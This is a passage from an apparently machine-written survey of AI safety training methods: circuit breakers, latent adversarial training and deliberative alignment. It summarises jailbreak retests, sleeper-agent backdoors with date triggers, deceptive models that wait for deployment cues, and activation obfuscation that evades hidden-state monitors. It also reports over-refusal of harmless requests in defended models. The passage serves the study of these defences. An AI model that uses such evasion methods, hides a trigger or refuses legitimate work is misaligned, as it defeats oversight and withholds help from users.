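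They argue that attackers can keep inventing new inputs, but harmful output always depends on the same kind of internal state, which is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A developer who disrupts that state doesn't have to foresee the inputs. They can claim both alignment and robustness for one method because a model that has lost the ability to give harmful answers won't give them to an ordinary user or to an attacker. A single attack that brings the harmful answers back would refute this claim by showing that the model never lost the ability.

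### The evidence, with and without an attack

Zou and colleagues tested two open models on HarmBench, scored the responses with its classifier, and checked the results by hand. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model carried out in six of the ten test conditions, and the average across all ten.

| Condition | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
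|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Suffix search | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Attack on input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

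The paper lists all ten conditions under "Robustness" and includes the one with no attack in the average. Excluding that condition hardly changes the result, since the new training still lowers the average from 78.9% to 10.3% for Mistral and from 40.9% to 4.1% for Llama. But the no-attack condition, in the top row, deserves a separate reading because it is the paper's best evidence about alignment, at least in the narrow sense of not producing harmful content. Mistral had received little training to refuse, and the new training cut its harmful answers to plain requests by more than 90%.

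For robustness, the most persuasive comparison is with R2D2, the version of Mistral that HarmBench trained on suffix attacks. R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against the suffix search (7.8% versus 11.2%) but averaged 31.7% over the ten conditions. Circuit breakers generalised much better, although they were not trained on any particular attack.

However, some of the attacks were weak. On the original Llama 3, hand-written jailbreaks and one of the automated methods succeeded less often than plain requests. We learn very little about a defence from an attack that does worse than a plain request. Zou and colleagues also used general-purpose attacks rather than ones designed to counter rerouting, and chose their training settings using a static set of attacks from HarmBench.

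The team repeated the experiment on a version of Mistral that accepts images, using 133 harmful pairs of image and text. They also tested a simpler alternative, a standing instruction to refuse anything harmful. Without an attack, the original model complied with 77.4% of the requests, the model with the instruction with 12.0%, and the model with circuit breakers with 2.3%. When the team altered the images to make the models begin their replies by agreeing, the figures were 91.0%, 96.2% and 14.3%. Someone who ran only the test without an attack would have concluded that the instruction prevented most of the harmful compliance.

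To test agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama 3 carried out 58% when asked directly and 82% when the tester forced its reply to begin with the name of a tool. Circuit breakers reduced these figures to 8% and 14%, and the model's score on a standard test of tool use rose slightly.

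Based on the agent results, Zou and colleagues suggested that circuit breakers might also prevent dishonesty or power-seeking, perhaps just by changing the training examples. Preventing these would be alignment in a much broader sense, but they didn't test it. Their experiments give some reason for caution, because models trained on one category of harm were protected best in that category, and protection in other categories depended on how similar the harms were.

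The paper also tests small classifiers, called probes, that read the unchanged model's internal states and stop the answer when those states look harmful. Over five conditions, the better probe cut Llama 3's average from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. Probes use the same data and almost the same idea as rerouting, but they add a safeguard around the model instead of changing it. The attackers in this comparison didn't know about the probe, so its figure probably makes it look better than it is.

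### Stronger attacks

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) re-examined the embedding attack. A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, before processing it. An embedding attack optimises these vectors directly instead of changing the text, so it needs access to the model's weights. Experience in other areas of machine learning suggested that an attack with no limits on these vectors should succeed every time, so the reported 9.6% success rate looked suspiciously low. Even on the Llama model without circuit breakers, the same attack had reached only 80.4% in the original table.

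Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimisation method and the starting point, without tuning either, and the attack's success rate rose to 51.7% on Llama and 57.2% on Mistral. When they collected 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted a request as a success if any answer was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models. Allowing more tries accounts for some of this last increase, but not for the earlier rise to 51.7%.

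The attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. It is unrealistic against a company that keeps its weights private, and the researchers recommend it mainly as a sanity check on claims of high robustness. The result therefore can't show that circuit breakers are worse than other methods, or that they are useless against weaker attackers. It does show that the 9.6% figure was low because the original attack was weak. It also counts against the claim about hazards, because a model that has lost the ability to produce harmful answers should not produce them for any input, however unrealistic.

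Attackers with far less access also succeeded, as Li, Han and colleagues reported later in 2024 in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers at the company Scale AI attacked defended versions of Llama 3 through an ordinary chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation of any length. Up to three people tried each request, and an attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both agreed that it was.

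The testers broke the circuit breaker model on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests, taking 13.9 minutes on average for a successful jailbreak. (The match with the embedding result is a coincidence.) Six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. The testers also broke Cygnet, a Gray Swan model that combines circuit breakers with other controls, on 70.4% of requests. Zou and colleagues had reported 0% on Cygnet for every attack except the one on embeddings. Cygnet had therefore looked more robust than the circuit breaker model under automated attacks, but it was less robust against these testers.

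Li and colleagues warn against comparing people and programs directly, because the two worked under different limits. The study also has no human success rate for Llama 3 without added defences, so it can't show how much protection the circuit breakers still gave.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) make that comparison in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using an automated attack that approaches a harmful goal gradually over several turns. With 20 attempts at each of ten goals, the attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit breaker model, only slightly less often than against the original. The automatic scorer's results did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so they produced five successful conversations by hand and studied those.

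To see how the model represented the final, harmful answer, they trained a probe to tell representations of harmful text from those of harmless text. The probe was trained on single-turn examples from the original training data and classified 99.9% of unseen examples correctly. They then gave the model the same harmful answer with more and more of the preceding conversation. The share of the answer that the probe classified as harmful generally fell, often sharply as soon as they included one earlier exchange. When they included the whole conversation, the probe classified most of the answer as harmless.

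This result contradicts the premise behind the hazard claim, because the model's state when it produces a harmful answer evidently depends on how an attacker elicits that answer. Rerouting disrupts states that resemble those in the training data, but a gradual conversation leads to the same words through different states. The researchers found nearly identical representations when they pasted the entire conversation into one message, so the effect does not require multiple turns.

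### Attacks designed to adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, retested 12 published defences. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, and they tested whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the effort required. By their standard, a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack of this kind breaks it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

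The researchers attacked circuit breakers using reinforcement learning. A second language model, given the method section of the circuit breaker paper, proposed a prompt, received the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per request. The researchers updated this model's weights to favour prompts that scored well. The attack had a 100% success rate on HarmBench, and they checked the results by hand to make sure it hadn't just fooled the grader. But the score depended partly on the probabilities that the defended model assigned to particular words, which most users of a commercial chatbot can't see.

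Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on existing attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't generalise to new attacks. The grouping is doubtful, since circuit breakers train on harmful content rather than a collection of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found changed representations, which better explain why this method fails.

A result of 100% also doesn't show how much harder the attacker had to work. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) is more informative on that point. It compares seven existing attacks with the paper's own, a trained model that sees only the target's answers. Each attack in the table could collect 512 answers to each of 60 harmful requests. The figures are the percentage of requests for which at least one answer was scored as clearly harmful.

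| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Many random variations of the request | 73 | 5 |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 33 | 5 |
| An earlier attacking model trained for the purpose | 72 | 13 |
| The new attacking model before training | 58 | 32 |
| The new attacking model after training | 73 | 62 |

Circuit breakers reduce attack success by 68 percentage points against random variations and by 11 against the trained attacker, so a company deciding whether to use the method would need to know which sort of attacker to expect. When Limbach and colleagues put a separate filter around the circuit breaker model, the trained attacker's success rate fell further, to 35%.

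These percentages come from an automatic grader, and such graders may be particularly unreliable here. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared several graders with human labels on answers to attacks and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that another grader had already marked as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals. They did not test circuit breakers, but they note that the method's garbled output may make grading even harder. Limbach and colleagues did have a person check some of the answers, and the correction lowered the figure for circuit breakers in particular. This problem affects the human jailbreak study less, because people judged every success.

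### Which claims survive

The retests refute both the claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output and the broader claim of high robustness to unseen attacks. Zou and colleagues had limited their conclusion to single-turn conversations, so the failures against human testers and gradual attacks fall outside it. The later failures still count against it, because the trained attackers needed only one message.

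The drop in harmful answers to plain requests is still valid, as is the protection against people who use ready-made jailbreaks or simply keep asking. These retests did not cover the image and agent experiments. Given the retest results for text, the figures for attacked images and forced tool calls are best read as results for those particular attacks. The figures without an attack don't have this limitation.

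The two groups also use different standards of success. Zou and colleagues mostly ask whether the model does less harm than before, and less than under rival methods, without losing its usefulness, while Nasr and colleagues ask whether a capable attacker can still get through. A method can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second, as circuit breakers did.

### What happens when nobody attacks

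A model that breaks down too readily will also do so in harmless conversations. Zou and colleagues checked for this with 500 harmless requests that real people had sent to ChatGPT, counting garbled answers as refusals. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% (11 requests to 31) for Llama. They considered this acceptable because Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

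Few real requests come close to a dangerous subject, so a random sample provides little information about those that do. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such requests in *X-Boundary*. They retrained Llama 3 with circuit breakers, adding multi-turn conversations to the training data, and the success rate of the gradual multi-turn attack fell from 34% to 10%. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming changed by less than one point. But refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 23.6% on XSTest, and from 8% to 36% and 13.7% to 52% on two similar benchmarks.

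Lu and colleagues attribute the refusals to an imprecise boundary between harmful and harmless requests. A question about what methamphetamine does to the body is represented much like harmful requests about the drug, so rerouting disrupts both. The figures come from a retrained model, not the one Zou's team released, and Lu's team was proposing a rival method that did better. Ordinary refusal training on the multi-turn data also raised refusals on XSTest to 27.2%, so circuit breakers are not the only cause.

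Several testers in the human jailbreak study similarly reported that the circuit breaker model produced gibberish when particular words came up, and that one such answer spoiled the rest of the conversation. One complained that this was "making normal conversations impossible". However, the testers spent their days on dangerous subjects, and some of their remarks may refer to another model in the study, which was trained to forget virology.

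Gibberish doesn't count as a harmful answer, but a model that produces it is far from the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues hoped to train. It's also unclear whether rerouting changes a model's recognition of harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) criticises circuit breakers for treating refusal as the main thing to control, without separating it from the model's representation of harmfulness. It cites experiments in which a model represented a request as harmful and complied anyway. The criticism is a little unfair to a method that trains on harmful answers, but the distinction matters. In the Microsoft experiments, a probe could already tell harmful from harmless single-turn text in the original Llama 3 with 99.7% accuracy. At least for such text, rerouting seems to have changed what the model does after recognising harm more than whether it recognises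 it.

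## Latent adversarial training: tested on jailbreaks, planted backdoors and unlearning

Circuit breakers disrupt a model's processing when its hidden states resemble those of known harmful text. Latent adversarial training also works on hidden states ("latent" means hidden), but it adds an attacker. During training, an algorithm alters the model's hidden states to push it towards a harmful answer, and the model learns to give a good answer anyway. The idea came from alignment researchers who were worried about a model that passes every test and then misbehaves once people rely on it, although the method sounds like a defence against hackers.

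### Failures that testers cannot produce

In ordinary adversarial training, a person or program searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developer trains the model on them. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) describes a model that this procedure might never correct. The model behaves well during training only so that it will be deployed, and it waits for evidence that training has ended before misbehaving.

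Christiano's example of such evidence was the factorization of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had found those primes when Hubinger wrote, but a model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication. If a model misbehaved only after seeing the right pair, testers could not produce the input that would trigger the misbehavior, yet someone might well publish the primes while the model was in use. Hubinger also mentioned a much simpler cue, the date.

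Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a bad input, such as any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048, rather than produce one. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to arise in deployment, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. Hubinger's training penalty depends on both estimates. Since nobody can run the model on an input that hasn't been produced, the overseer has to judge the model's behaviour partly by examining its internals. Christiano had also suggested letting the adversary directly control some of the model's internal computation, with limits, because an adversary with too much control could make any model fail.

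Hubinger considered random failures too. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with an unknown probability p at each step, that every value of p is equally likely beforehand, and that the model has passed n tests. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in m steps of deployment is then

1 − ∫₀¹ pᵐ · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = m / (n + m + 1).

If deployment lasts as long as testing did, the chance is about 50%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 99 tests for every step of deployment. Even this assumes that deployment looks exactly like the tests, and a model that waits for a cue exploits any difference.

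### Redwood's attempt at very low failure rates

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, tried ordinary adversarial training on a small version of the problem, at Christiano's suggestion. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would never fail catastrophically in deployment. A language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and any sentence describing an injury to a character served as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each sentence for injury, and the system discarded those above a threshold.

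Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would accept. They worked by hand at first, and later with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The team also used GPT-3 to paraphrase some of the early examples. In all, the team added about 19,000 examples to the training data.

Adversarial training did not improve the classifier's performance on ordinary inputs. Of 100,033 new story snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two before this training and two after. It was already very reliable because the team had set a strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. On this task, human raters still found the sentences that passed almost as good as unfiltered ones.

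Ziegler and colleagues had so few failures to count that they instead measured how long attackers took to fool the classifier. This is a security measure, although the study began with an alignment concern. Contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes.

Doubling the effort does not come close to ruling out failure. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive, and that the classifier often failed because it didn't understand the text. Missing an injury for that reason is a very different problem from having a model that understands the situation and waits for an opportunity to misbehave. Larger classifiers might well have scored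 better without teaching anyone much about alignment.

### An adversary inside the model

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues let the adversary change a model's hidden states rather than its input text. They suspected that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities rather than removing them. They also expected hidden states to represent ideas more abstractly than words do, so that one change to them might have the same effect as many different inputs. For Hubinger's waiting model, the adversary would only need to find the internal change that the factors of RSA-2048 would have caused, without finding the factors themselves.

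Training alternates between attack and defence. Take a harmful request, a good answer g (usually a refusal) and a bad answer b. Let h be the model's hidden states for the request and δ the adversary's change to them. P(b | h + δ) is the probability that the model gives the bad answer after the change. The adversary searches for the δ that minimises

L_attack = −log P(b | h + δ) − log(1 − P(g | h + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

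The attack searches for a change δ to the hidden states, of length at most ε, that makes the bad answer likely and the good one unlikely. It takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and shrinks δ back to length ε whenever δ exceeds it. The researchers usually apply the attack at four layers, with a separate limit at each, and only to the tokens of the request.

The developer then holds δ fixed and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

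L_model = −log P(g | h + δ) − log(1 − P(b | h + δ)) + L_benign.

The first two terms reverse the adversary's aims. L_benign is computed on ordinary conversations without any perturbation and keeps the model useful. In the Llama 3 experiments, it penalised the model when its answers moved away from the original model's. Training alternates between the adversary and the model. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latent adversarial training as a baseline, runs 16 steps of the adversary's search and then four updates to the model's weights.

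Stephen Casper and colleagues had published an untargeted version for language models earlier in 2024. Their adversary maximises the loss on the good answer, −log P(g | h + δ), without steering the model towards any particular bad one. Casper's team wanted protection against failures that developers had not foreseen. The targeted version by Sheshadri and colleagues makes better use of what developers already know, but it requires examples of the bad behaviour.

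Neither version includes a realistic attacker. Users can't edit hidden states, and a given perturbation may not match any text that a user could type. The researchers chose the limit ε by trying several values, and it doesn't measure how far a real jailbreak or trigger would move the hidden states. The inner adversary is a training tool, and researchers have to test whether it prepares a model for real failures.

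Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on three problems.

| | Jailbreaks | Backdoors | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inner adversary tries to elicit | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, without using the trigger | Text the model should forget |
| Training that it strengthens | Refusal training | Training on preferred and rejected answers | Three existing unlearning methods |
| Test inputs | Plain requests and five kinds of attack | Prompts with and without the trigger | Knowledge tests, in some cases repeated after brief retraining |
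| Reported number | Attack success rate | Average harmlessness score from another model | Test score |

### Jailbreaks

For Llama 3, the team combined refusal training with perturbations to both hidden states and embeddings. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, according to the StrongREJECT grader.

| Attack | Original Llama 3 | Refusal training | Refusal training with both perturbations |
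|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Requests refined by another language model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, an automated search for words | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus suffix search | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Over the five attacks, the average attack success rate falls from 21.8% to 7.2% with refusal training alone and to 2.2% when perturbations are added. Extra refusal training therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't separate the effect of hidden-state perturbations from that of embedding perturbations. The success rates may be too high for all three models, because the researchers estimated by hand that, in some cases, most of the attacks the grader marked as successful had failed.

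The main comparison was with R2D2, the adversarially trained model that came with the HarmBench benchmark. R2D2 training keeps a pool of harmful requests with attack suffixes attached, and repeatedly updates some of the suffixes by automated search so that they work against the model as it changes. The model trains to refuse these requests and also trains on ordinary conversations. On Llama 2, refusal training with latent perturbations needed nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many because searching for text is slow. The latent version matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about one thirty-sixth of the GPU time.

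None of the attacks was designed to defeat latent adversarial training. The researchers also manually jailbroke their Llama 3 model by presenting a harmful request as a question about history. They described the model as a demonstration of one technique rather than a product.

They reported few side effects. The trained Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, and its general knowledge score fell by 2.5 points. Later tests by Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, were much less favourable. Latent adversarial training reduced Llama 3's score on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 45.8%, and the model refused 99.6% of requests in a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama 2's score for handling harmless inputs fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

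Le and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which also refused 97.3% of the harmless requests that look dangerous, so that benchmark hardly separates the two methods. The loss in mathematics is harder to dismiss. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured general knowledge, conversation and compliance, but their general measures included no mathematics test. A company that wanted only to stop attacks might accept a model that refuses almost every borderline question, but someone who wanted the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would count this as a failure.

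### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues deliberately trained such models. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, a trigger similar to the date cue in Hubinger's earlier post. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

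Adversarial training even hid the problem from the testers. They found prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, and the researchers trained the models on these. The models stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger, which they had learned to recognise more precisely.

Sheshadri and colleagues instead used five models from a 2024 competition in finding backdoors, whose organisers had planted a secret trigger word or phrase in each. When the prompt contained the trigger, the model would give harmful help that it otherwise avoided. The team acted as though it did not know the triggers and knew only roughly what they caused. It took its examples of harmful answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, released by Bai and colleagues, rather than from the backdoored models.

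The baseline was direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. In the latent version, an adversary perturbs the model's hidden states to reverse the preference, and the model learns to keep the preference despite the perturbations. The researchers ran each method with and without a competition team's guesses at the triggers. The table shows scores for four of the models when the true trigger was present. The scores come from a model that the competition's organisers had trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, and higher scores mean safer answers.

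| Model | Before | Preference training | With latent perturbations | Preference training with guessed triggers | With guessed triggers and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

On the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the backdoor. Latent perturbations helped substantially in every case, more than knowing the approximate trigger did.

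The paper describes this as removing the backdoors, which overstates the result. If a backdoor were gone, the trigger would make no difference. After latent adversarial training without guessed triggers, models B, C and D scored about 3.9, 3.9 and 4.0 on prompts without the trigger. Adding the trigger still lowered their scores by 1.1, 3.9 and 1.5 points. An odd string of characters might slightly lower any model's score, but that is unlikely to explain model C's 3.9-point drop.

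### Two readings of the same backdoor

Sheshadri and colleagues give two reasons for studying backdoors. Backdoors are a practical security threat, because someone could plant one by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. They are also concrete examples of faults that are very hard to find. *Sleeper Agents* likewise discusses both poisoning and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to serve some other goal. People worried about deceptive alignment can use a backdoored model as a model organism, a deliberately flawed model on which they can test remedies.

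Each reading calls for a different test. If the backdoor is an attack, the tester should assume that whoever planted it knew about latent adversarial training and designed the backdoor to survive it. The competition's organisers had not designed their backdoors this way, because they made the models for another purpose. In security terms, the backdoor experiment was therefore a static test, even though the inner adversary adapts to the model throughout training.

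If the backdoor is a model organism, the main issue is how closely it resembles a flaw that might arise by itself. Nobody would have chosen a naturally deceptive model's trigger, which might be a combination of many small signs that the model is no longer in training. The model might then do something much harder to recognise than answering a harmful request. A method could work on the planted backdoor but not on a naturally deceptive model, or the reverse.

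The paper nonetheless suggests that latent adversarial training "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Unlike a developer facing that problem, the researchers knew that each model had a backdoor and roughly what it did, and the targeted adversary relied on that knowledge. They also needed the true triggers to test whether the training had worked. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can apply the same training but can't run the same test.

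The untargeted version needs less knowledge of the bad behaviour than the targeted version, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that on jailbreaks it performed about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. They also tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones, since the original sleeper agents were hardest to correct when they were large.

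The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that developers who suspect a backdoor, and can guess what kind of harm it leads to, may be able to weaken it without finding the trigger. They could also use the training as a precaution against specific behaviours they fear. Covert behaviour that nobody planted or anticipated needs other tests.

### Unlearning

Unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, doesn't fit neatly under either security or alignment. A model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can't help anyone make one, regardless of its dispositions or how clever the attack is.

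Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. The existing method trained the model on a version of the books with the distinctive details replaced, and the team strengthened it by also training the model away from the original text. They then added latent adversarial training, in which the inner adversary perturbed the model's hidden states to bring that text back. To test the unlearning, they tried to recover the knowledge by asking in Spanish, using jailbreaks, and putting summaries or passages from the books in the prompt. With summaries in the prompt, the model's familiarity score was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after the strengthened method, and 0.039 after adding latent perturbations. Adding the perturbations also lowered the model's general knowledge score slightly further, from 45.6% to 43.9%.

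A more serious experiment tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The team trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, to forget a collection of documents and then tested it with multiple-choice questions. One of the two training methods, gradient ascent, makes the model less likely to produce the documents' words. Gradient ascent alone reduced the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding latent perturbations reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

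The researchers then took two examples from the forgotten documents and retrained the model on them up to 20 times. With gradient ascent, the biology score returned to 63.0%, slightly above where it had started, but it reached only 55.4% when latent perturbations were added. The other method, which maps the hidden states of forbidden text to a random direction, reached 50.3% without latent perturbations and 43.0% with them. Across the experiments, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for ordinary unlearning and 59.9% for latent adversarial training.

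Relearning is an easy attack on a model that anyone can download. For any model, the result is also evidence about what the training did. Two examples can't contain the answers to a broad biology test, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues had hoped that latent adversarial training would remove the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. They wrote that their results supported this hypothesis without confirming it, and the relearning test gives good reason to doubt that the method removes knowledge.

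### What the training changes inside a model

Later work has tried to replace the inner search with something simpler. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, which Lei Yu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, the starting point is a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They found that quite different jailbreaks all work partly by weakening the signal along this direction. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, the training removes the signal from the hidden states of some harmful requests,

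h′ = h − (r · h) r,

and teaches the model to refuse anyway. This needs no search for a perturbation, so it is cheap. It also commits the developer to a particular theory of how attacks work, and an attack that works in another way falls outside the training.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, a late 2024 paper by Luke Bailey and colleagues, including Sheshadri and Casper, tested monitors that read a model's hidden states for signs of harm. Attacks optimised both to evade a monitor and to jailbreak the model could often reduce the monitor's detection rate from 100% to zero while still succeeding as jailbreaks 90% of the time. The researchers also trained backdoored models whose hidden states looked normal to several detectors. On a harder task, writing database queries, disguising the hidden states lowered the model's performance. The results weaken the hope that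 a modest region around the usual hidden states covers most of the ways in which a model can produce harm, though they don't refute latent adversarial training, which is a different method from the monitors.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that latent adversarial training produces a narrow set of training cases when its adversary aims at a single harmful answer. It proposes searching for several different harmful behaviours at once.

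R2D2's adversary works on text, but a study of its training shows how a model can become robust without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated R2D2's training on one Mistral model and tested it at several points. At steps 50 and 100, a fixed set of suffix attacks never succeeded, but the model also refused every safe prompt in the over-refusal test XSTest. At step 50, it gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless requests.

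With further training, the model became more useful and less robust. By step 500 it refused 22.8% of the safe prompts, and the fixed attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. New attacks that the researchers generated against the step-500 model succeeded 61.3% of the time. The gap was wider at step 250, when the fixed attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time and new ones 41.5%.

Lan and colleagues also looked for the direction in the hidden states that best controlled refusal. This direction moved from a late layer to an early one during training, but refusal still depended on little more than one dimension. They could restore refusals in the later models by intervening on the direction, but this also made the models refuse safe requests more often and give less useful help.

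By 2026 researchers were applying latent adversarial training for both security and alignment. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop a model from leaking private information. Le and colleagues use it to shape a model's character, training it to agree with 45 statements describing good traits, such as choosing words with care, and to reject 21 describing bad ones, while an inner adversary pushes for the opposite answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) takes a similar approach.

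Le and colleagues describe personality training that contains no harmful requests, but they evaluate it mainly with jailbreaks. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 27% to zero on Llama 3, but only from 40% to 34% on Llama 2. When they reversed the answers so that Llama 3 learned to endorse the bad traits, one automated attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% on the original model, so the content of the statements seems to matter. But resistance to suffix attacks does not establish that a model is conscientious or agreeable. Testing for those traits would require observing how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

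## Deliberative alignment: tested against jailbreaks, then against covert behaviour

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether deliberative alignment, a training method it had developed, made models harder to jailbreak. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the method to retrain two models and measured how often they deceived people when there was no attacker.

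### Learning the rules and how to apply them

The method suits reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Melody Guan and colleagues introduced it in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) to correct two weaknesses of earlier safety training. Models had to answer at once, however difficult the request, and they had to infer the developer's rules from large sets of labelled examples instead of learning the rules directly. Even Constitutional AI uses its written principles only to label training data.

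OpenAI begins with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each training prompt x, its researchers give the model the part of the company's policy that covers that kind of request, s. The model then writes a chain of thought c, which refers to the policy, and an answer y. A judge, which is another model with access to the policy, filters out poor examples. Finally, the researchers delete s and fine-tune the model on what remains, minimising

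−log p(c, y | x).

Since the policy no longer appears in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules and reason from them. During the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model answers more prompts and the judge scores its answers against the policy. People write the policy but none of the example answers. OpenAI's "safe completions", introduced with GPT-5, use the same two stages but change what the reinforcement learning stage rewards.

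OpenAI illustrates the result with o1, a reasoning model it released in December 2024. A user sends an encoded request for help in hiding from the police. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, notes that the user is trying to trick it, reviews the rules on assisting crime, and then refuses. Wei and colleagues had traced such jailbreaks to gaps in the refusal examples. A model that works out what a request means before applying a rule may not need a refusal example for every form the request could take.

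### The first evaluation: jailbreaks and over-refusal

OpenAI's main chart compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered and on its resistance to the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT. Resistance was measured with goodness@0.1, which scores how safe a model's answers were under the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best for each harmful request. This is much stricter than an average over all techniques, although the techniques still come from a fixed list. No other model in the chart matched o1 on both scores.

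OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published two months later, gives scores for o1 and GPT-4o on the same two benchmarks and several other tests. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Jailbreaks collected from human testers | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Attacks written against o3-mini, share without an unsafe answer | 0.50 | 0.63 |
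| XSTest, share of safe prompts answered | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Harmless requests with images, share answered | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Harmful requests with images, share without an unsafe answer | 0.99 | 0.96 |

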